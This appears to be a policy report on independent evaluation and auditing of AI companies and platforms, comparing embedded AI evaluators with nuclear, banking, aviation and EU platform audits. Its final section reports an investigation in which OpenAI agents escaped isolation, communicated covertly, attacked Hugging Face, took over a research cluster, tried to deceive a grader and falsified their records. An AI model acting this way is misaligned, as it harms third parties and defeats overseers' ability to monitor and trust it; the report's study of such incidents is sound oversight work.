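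OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That is a meaningful concession, but ordinary employees can talk to a colleague without asking permission. Most employees can't open every file at their company either, so the approved list seems a clearer departure from Altman's promise than any particular missing document.

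### Why companies limit access

AI companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to competitors, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable, because the field is small and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who has spent months inside one company will still know its training methods when they start work at the other.

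Security is the other main reason. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed information about safeguards could help people exploit them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows the company to withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. These grounds are sensible but broad, because almost any information about an unreleased model could be classed as intellectual property.

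The test of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research published in October put fewer limits on what evaluators could see, and protected OpenAI's secrets mostly by limiting what they could carry away. During this pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, their two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone from the company accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several flaws in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, which illustrates a drawback of short visits.

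Giving evaluators access to Slack is harder, because it may contain legal advice, medical information and salary disputes. OpenAI could still let them search its training and safety teams' channels on a company device, after a lawyer had removed privileged messages and recorded how many. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. But if the company's own model wrote the summaries, the evaluators would be relying on the kind of system they had come to test.

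### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told CNBC that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", while Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak blame the dismissals on their contacts with outside evaluators.

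Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed researchers and to outsiders. OpenAI disputed Balesni's characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. All three researchers later called the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

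The two accounts of the dismissals could both be true. A researcher who gave an evaluator a confidential document could have broken a written rule and also been dismissed for talking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or an inconvenient conversation without knowing what information the researchers shared and whether the evaluators already had permission to see it.

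Apollo's terms could worsen the effect on other employees. Anyone not on the approved list must expect Apollo to tell OpenAI before they can discuss a problem properly, and after October many would probably keep quiet.

### How embedding has worked in other industries

Other industries have had inspectors inside companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each nuclear power plant. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors report to one of the commission's regional offices and have traditionally moved to another plant after at most seven years. The plant's managers can't choose them, dismiss them or edit their findings.

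Having inspectors on site didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had continued for years. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. Inspectors knew about some symptoms, such as acid deposits, but didn't recognise what they meant. The operator later admitted that its employees had also given the commission false information. An embedded AI evaluator could similarly see a strange training result repeatedly without understanding it.

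Banking offers more evidence about how familiarity affects examiners. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee described seeing this set in within three weeks on the job. If that one person's impression is at all typical, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaces its lead examiners much too late to prevent the problem, since it does so every five years. The office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports and that the examiners hadn't pressed for them.

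Examiners do seem to make banks more careful. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied savings institutions in the American South whose regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its supervisory staff. With fewer examinations, the institutions took more risks and more of them failed.

Examiners' ratings also depend on who employs them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) studied banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often, although both groups applied the same rules to the same banks. AI companies could reveal similar differences by having two evaluators take turns on one question, which isn't possible with OpenAI's four separate briefs.

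The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually and deal with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee later reported that in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these employees had perceived undue pressure and 29% had worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of them also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes, but they hadn't told the FAA.

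Congress changed the reporting lines in 2020. The FAA must now approve these employees individually, and managers may not interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

OpenAI's assessors are in a stronger position than Boeing's employees because OpenAI doesn't set their salaries or decide their promotions. But unlike nuclear inspectors, they have no legal right to be in the building, and they lose access if OpenAI ends the agreement. Rotating the assessors would not give them that right.

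### Contract terms that protect findings

Until the law gives evaluators rights of access and publication, they have to negotiate these rights with companies. A right to publish needs a deadline for the company's review, because otherwise the company could hold back a warning until after it has released the model. A contract could give the company 14 days to ask for redactions, then let the evaluator publish. Reports of security flaws may need a longer delay so that the company can fix the flaws before attackers read about them.

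The contract should list the permitted reasons for redaction. Apollo's terms do part of this by ruling out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo might therefore be able to publish the finding that training had rewarded subversion but not the records that prove it, and OpenAI could dismiss the finding as unsupported. A referee acceptable to both sides could read the full text and decide whether a passage is really confidential.

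Brundage and colleagues want directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators to receive the unredacted report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This would reduce the damage from heavy redaction as long as someone who can act on the findings reads them. After last summer's pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own authority which parts OpenAI had redacted.

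Apollo has won better terms on this point. It can publicly explain how redactions and limits on access affected its conclusions, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. But it isn't required to do so, and a requirement would protect readers better. An evaluator hoping for a second contract might not mention a file the company had refused to show it. If every report had to list refused requests, the evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether to embarrass the company, and readers could compare companies.

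Apollo can't publish anything it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the monitoring had failed for a weekend, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for the failure in the logs, but those might be outside the agreed scope. In that case, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule usefully keeps rumours out of the report, but it would be much fairer if a refusal automatically entitled Apollo to see the relevant records.

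Transluce has to accept that it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may include the company's most capable models, and the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce could at least ask for permission to publish these results once OpenAI releases the model or stops using it.

#### Protection for evaluators and employees

Evaluators who work without a contract need protection from lawsuits by the company. A legal safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that nobody will sue researchers for good-faith safety testing. Researchers also ask for a technical safe harbour, which would stop the company from closing their accounts for sending the harmful requests that such testing requires.

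Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers called for both kinds of protection. One of them, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, had worked on attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data or steal parts of a commercial model. A company's security staff could mistake such research for theft. Software companies have long dealt with this problem by publishing rules for outside testers and paying them for the flaws they find.

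A safe harbour that is too generous could protect careless testers, or companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want it to apply only to people who follow established good practice, and to leave no gap in liability. For example, a researcher could demonstrate a flaw that exposes customers' personal data by copying one record, and shouldn't have legal protection for copying a million.

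Employees need separate protection because an evaluator's contract may not protect them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, prohibits developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as Apollo could have less protection than one who took it to the government.

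US law forbids the directors and officers of a listed company to mislead or coerce its financial auditor, so the auditor, unlike an AI evaluator, doesn't have to negotiate for honest answers. Legislators could copy that rule for AI companies and also forbid them to punish an employee for truthfully answering an authorised evaluator's questions. A company could write that protection for employees into its contracts now. It should also let employees contact evaluators confidentially, except to share information that the evaluators have no permission to see.

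## Legally required audits of hiring tools and online platforms

Two laws already require many employers in New York City and the largest online platforms in Europe to hire independent auditors. These audits cover deployers rather than developers. The laws show how requiring audits affects the supply and independence of auditors.

### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. These duties have applied since July 2023.

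The audit centres on one calculation:

**impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often**

Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and passes 240 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

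Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit under another law. The auditor doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability. Nor does the auditor have to check whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that selected applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

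This narrow test needs little more than a spreadsheet and some knowledge of statistics, so finding people to do it was fairly easy. Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI sell these audits, as does DCI Consulting, which already advised employers on discrimination law. The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. They require no licence or technical qualification. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

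Groves and colleagues also found that auditors had trouble getting data. Employers usually buy these tools, so the vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' sex and race, if anyone recorded them. The rules address this by allowing a single audit to pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

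Pooling employers' data saves auditors a lot of time, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose ten employers each screen 500 men and 500 women with the same tool. At nine of them, it passes 40% of the men and 40% of the women, but at the tenth it passes 40% of the men and only 20% of the women. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.95, which is close to parity, even though the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5.

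### How employers avoided the audits

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters make the real decisions and that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can easily check this.

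*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that the employer was exempt, perhaps because it didn't use a covered tool, or that it was ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

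The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

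The department relied heavily on complaints, but received only two about hiring tools in the law's first two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Anyone who tried to complain may have had trouble getting through, since three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

Fines start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000, far more than the simple calculations in an audit would cost, but it was very unlikely to have to pay.

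The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They expect stricter enforcement, as does the law firm DLA Piper. Stricter enforcement would bring more work to both DLA Piper and DCI Consulting, which published Timko and Schmidt's article. It is unclear how much the department has changed since.

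### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its many duties, such as dealing with reports of illegal content, protecting children, and assessing how it might harm elections or people's mental health.

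The European Commission publishes a list of the services the EU law covers, so a platform, unlike a New York employer, can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. Amazon and Zalando challenged their listing in the EU's General Court and lost, but both have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services then due for an audit had published one.

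The law also has more detailed independence rules than New York's:

- An auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell them in the 12 months after it.
- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The first rule covers only non-audit services "related to the matters audited", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, although *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes it as covering all non-audit services. A firm could therefore give a platform tax advice and audit its child safety measures in the same year. Ten years is also a long time to keep the same auditor, given that Gujarat's factories had to change auditors after three and still got false reports.

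Large accounting firms did most of the audits. The table shows who audited the 19 services in the first round, for which reports came out in late 2024. Its totals are based on the services Zornetta names, which gives Ernst & Young (EY) one more than the article's own total.

| Auditor | Number | Services |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, four other Google services, Pinterest, Snapchat |
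| Deloitte | 4 | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | 3 | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | X |
| Holistic AI | 1 | Wikipedia |

Accounting firms had an advantage in the first round of audits. The Commission adopted its detailed audit rules only in October 2023, after the first period under audit had begun. Auditors had to assemble teams quickly and judge compliance with dozens of duties per service. The accounting firms had enough staff, and they already had ISAE 3000, a general international standard for auditing things other than accounts. Nearly all the first-round auditors used it.

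EY was already the financial auditor of Apple, Meta, Pinterest and the parent companies of Google and Snapchat. The law allows a company's financial auditor to audit its platforms too, because a financial audit is not a "non-audit service". But a harsh report on Instagram could put EY's much larger contract to audit Meta's accounts at risk. A measure of how much an auditor depends on a platform should therefore include the fees from both audits.

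### What the auditors left out

The platform auditors had the kind of access that many AI evaluators want. The law requires platforms to give auditors all relevant data and access to their premises, and confidentiality must not harm the audit. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Researchers who read the reports still found them shallow, so a lack of access can't fully explain the shallowness.

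One reason is that the auditors let the platforms define the standards they were audited against. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law was vague, EY used Meta's definitions. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, which Meta took to mean a 24-hour block after at least seven violations in a year. EY could check whether Meta applied that rule, but not whether the rule was strict enough.

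Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found the same problem in audits of advertising to children. Platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. In Facebook's audit, this meant going by the age users had given, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. EY wrote that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate.

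Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on a few duties that involve algorithms. KPMG said it couldn't tell whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the year, and TikTok got a worse verdict as a result. YouTube got a good verdict based on claims that had no published figures to support them. If this is typical, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who say little about what they couldn't check. But Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence.

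All three accounting firms also disclaimed any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked, according to Holznagel. This omission is striking because the platforms determine what hundreds of millions of people see. The firms may have feared liability, because these ISAE 3000 audits offer "reasonable assurance", meaning the auditor positively states that the information is materially correct. Zornetta thinks such assurance is nearly impossible without agreed benchmarks.

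The auditors also skipped duties that the Commission was already investigating, saying it might have evidence they hadn't seen. In the first round, EY gave no verdict on 14 of the 66 duties that applied to Facebook. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 permits auditors to skip these duties, and that these are the ones where an audit would be most useful. FTI Consulting examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported weaknesses in them.

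The accounting firms haven't changed their approach. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at the online shop Shein. A platform under investigation therefore gets a less thorough audit than one that isn't.

#### Cases where someone else checked

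Courts, regulators and researchers have since examined some of the same questions as the auditors. Platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. EY confirmed that Facebook users could choose one, but didn't mention campaigners' complaint that the choice didn't last, which a tester could have checked by closing and reopening the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court sided with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to preserve users' choices. Meta appealed.

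FTI was more ambitious, but it still concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, even though the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to provide that access.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. They cite a study that used a few dozen fake accounts to examine the explanations TikTok sometimes gives for recommending a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok said that 34% of its recommendations appeared because "You commented on similar videos". Reading TikTok's documents would probably not have exposed this.

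### What the audits revealed and changed

In the first round, auditors criticized every platform except Wikipedia. Deloitte found that Booking.com, which was paying for the audit, met only 33 of the 80 duties that applied to it and failed 17. Deloitte had too little evidence to judge the other 30. Auditors also found errors or omissions in many of the platforms' public content moderation reports, which outsiders had long distrusted but couldn't check.

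Even the weak audits revealed information that the platforms had kept private. Before EY's report, few people outside Meta could have known about the seven-violation rule. Campaigners and regulators can now argue that it is too lenient.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The table shows the share of verdicts that were negative.

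| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Explain recommendations and offer choices | 13–25% | 0% |
| Publish full reports on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from approved expert groups | 0% | 23% |

The overall improvement is encouraging, and annual audits probably contributed. Platforms must respond in writing to an auditor's recommendations within a month and justify any they reject, whereas a New York employer can ignore a bad impact ratio. But KPMG is one of the auditors, and its figures count auditors' opinions, which may change even if the platforms' compliance doesn't. The shares for all duties also exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, including many under investigation. The perfect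 result for recommender systems is hard to trust because the auditors declined to give an opinion on the algorithms.

Wikipedia's results show that an audit score can be a poor measure of compliance. It passed on all 77 of its duties in the first round, then had the highest share of negative verdicts in the second. Part of the change comes from KPMG's method, which applied a single verdict on an article of the law to every duty within it. Such a sharp decline in compliance within a year would still be surprising, and a stricter audit seems at least as likely.

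FTI has remained willing to contradict its clients. In the third round it failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected the site's argument against checking every visitor's age. AliExpress, which had used KPMG in the first round, rated fraud on its site as a very low risk. FTI replied that AliExpress "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective" against illegal and unsafe products. Three difficult clients are too few to prove that FTI is stricter than the accounting firms, since these services may have more problems than the ones those firms audit. A regulator could test this by assigning FTI and an accounting firm to audit the same platform.

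### ChatGPT's first compulsory audit

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That brought the total to 28 services, and the three new ones must comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). A service's first audit is due within 16 months of joining the list (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*), so ChatGPT's should be finished by the end of 2027.

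OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, but it will have less control over access than it has with Apollo Research or Transluce, because the EU auditor will be entitled to all relevant data. The audit will cover ChatGPT as a service to the public in Europe. It won't be a general examination of how OpenAI trains its models or cover models that only OpenAI's staff use.

An accounting firm could audit ChatGPT at short notice, but it might use OpenAI's own definitions, as EY used Meta's when it audited Meta. The Commission has made this harder for protections for children. Its July 2025 guidelines say that asking users their age isn't enough, and most platforms now compare their own practices with the guidelines. There appear to be no comparable guidelines on how a chatbot should treat an adult in distress. Unless the Commission writes some before the audit begins, the auditor will have to set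 its own standard or use OpenAI's.

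## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Three outside researchers investigated the incident. Unlike the auditors of Europe's largest platforms, they had no legal right to the evidence they needed and depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. METR published its report on the agents' behaviour on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

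### The investigators and their terms

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, where Wijk is chief scientist. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research and worked under contract to METR. OpenAI invited the two organisations in, but it is unclear how they chose these three people or whether OpenAI could have rejected any of them.

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the incident, and the researchers began work in OpenAI's offices that evening. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the assessment would inform its own technical report.

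The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. METR had called in July for investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the OpenAI investigation, METR couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing, and the model's training was out of scope.

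OpenAI also set the investigation's formal period, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records came from the last seven days. The period excluded the agents' first unauthorised messages to one another, in May, and their takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. That use was worth about $400,000, roughly a year's pay for one researcher at the middle of METR's advertised range.

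OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Apollo Research's later agreement, by contrast, rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

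### Three visits

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and the evidence grew each time. In the table below, a "transcript" is the record of one agent's reasoning and actions.

| Visit | Records | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full copy of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
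| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The main kinds of message, but not how well the agents were organised |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | How the agents organised themselves, and that some had falsified their records |

During the second visit, the researchers estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. After the third delivery, the researchers sampled 100 messages of all kinds and identified the likely author of all but one. Given the sample size, missing agents could still have written up to about 5% of the messages.

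Most of what made the inquiry valuable came after 31 July, when it was planned to end. On 3 August METR asked for broader records, but offered to proceed without them if it could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take substantial time to assemble. Four days later METR submitted a draft warning that important events might be missing, and OpenAI then collected most of the missing transcripts. The prospect of publishing that warning was probably METR's best bargaining tool. OpenAI still deserves some credit, because it could have accepted the less complete report.

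### What the agents did, and why

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

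The agents' motive was the most surprising finding. Unintended faults in the test made many of their tasks impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they tried to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader worked.

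Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately created false entries, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's technical report covers May to July, so it answers some questions METR had agreed not to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also found that the more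 serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during one of the main model's training runs.

These admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing, but METR could not check them. Its public review was narrow, and the terms excluded confirming anything in OpenAI's report, which METR didn't see before it was published. CrowdStrike, a security firm, did a broader review to help OpenAI validate its findings, but it was working for the company's lawyers and doesn't appear to have published its own report.

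OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online, while METR thinks learning about the grader mattered more. Both motives were common. When an AI tool classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, it found 97 interested in the grader and 89 interested in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, is closer to METR's view, since it acknowledges that many agents continued the attack when they already had the right answer. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that wants to fool the grader.

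The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Yet METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report establishes whether they are.

### Investigating AI agents with AI agents

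Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript, and reading 1,300 of them would take about 80 people a year. The three researchers had six days on site and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating.

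Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. It made some ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to favour the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second copy of Sol review the case, and its review suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. Greenblatt jokingly called the whole exercise a "slop-vestigation". In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Wijk described the AI analysis as above all "very credulous".

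METR found no case in which Sol lied to the researchers, but it isn't confident it would have noticed one. A model from another developer could have re-read a sample of the transcripts as a check. OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor to see its logs, but a freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitoring software on its own incidents of unauthorised access. The software missed the most worrying incident because it treated the targets as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. Investigators who rely on AI tools should therefore have them examine an agent's actions separately from its explanations.

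Some of METR's numbers are more reliable than others. The count of 1,200 agents that used the message board is probably sound, because it came from a simple text search. The count of 700 that joined the attack depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as joining. The 96 falsified transcripts are a minimum, since an earlier search for deception missed this kind of falsification and the later one still missed a case involving the agent that started the message board.

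The falsified records also raise the possibility of more skilful tampering, which would be hard to detect. Every false entry the researchers found was a small and fairly obvious experiment. METR argues that if agents had learned to erase their tracks completely, there would probably also be signs of partly successful attempts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out undetected tampering. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, and by then agents had enough control of its host system to delete or edit messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important.

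### The critics and the reply

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, said in the article that The Indian Express republished that the investigation covered a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. Shlegeris considers the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure more useful for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company has fixed the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the argument that trade secrets justify tight limits on access. Khlaaf points out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

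The researchers also had little time. They stayed in the office until ten at night, and Cotra said they did not learn about some of the most important features of the incident, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, until their last day there. They left several lines of inquiry unfinished. For example, they discovered one of the agents' most ambitious experiments on the grader too late to find out whether it had worked.

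The inquiry did reveal much that OpenAI's earlier statements had not, including how many agents took part, what most of them were trying to do and that some had falsified their records. METR calls the inquiry an excellent precedent, and an OpenAI spokesperson called it an important one. Both organisations have an interest in that view, but METR's report also sets out most of the limits that critics raise.

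The inquiry gives a good account of what the agents did in one week. But as critics rightly point out, it can't show why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, or whether the company's repairs will work. Plane crash investigators expect to examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft.

### How independent the inquiry was

The inquiry did well on financial independence. The $400,000 in free computing was used for the investigation and not for METR's other work, although METR does generally depend on AI companies for such help. The inquiry was also organisationally independent, because OpenAI had no authority over the researchers' employers. Shlegeris's public criticism of the terms is some evidence of this organisational independence.

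Personal independence is harder to judge. In other work, METR has disclosed personal ties to AI company employees, but that doesn't show that Wijk, Cotra or Greenblatt had such a tie to anyone involved in the incident. A short declaration from each of them would have settled whether they did.

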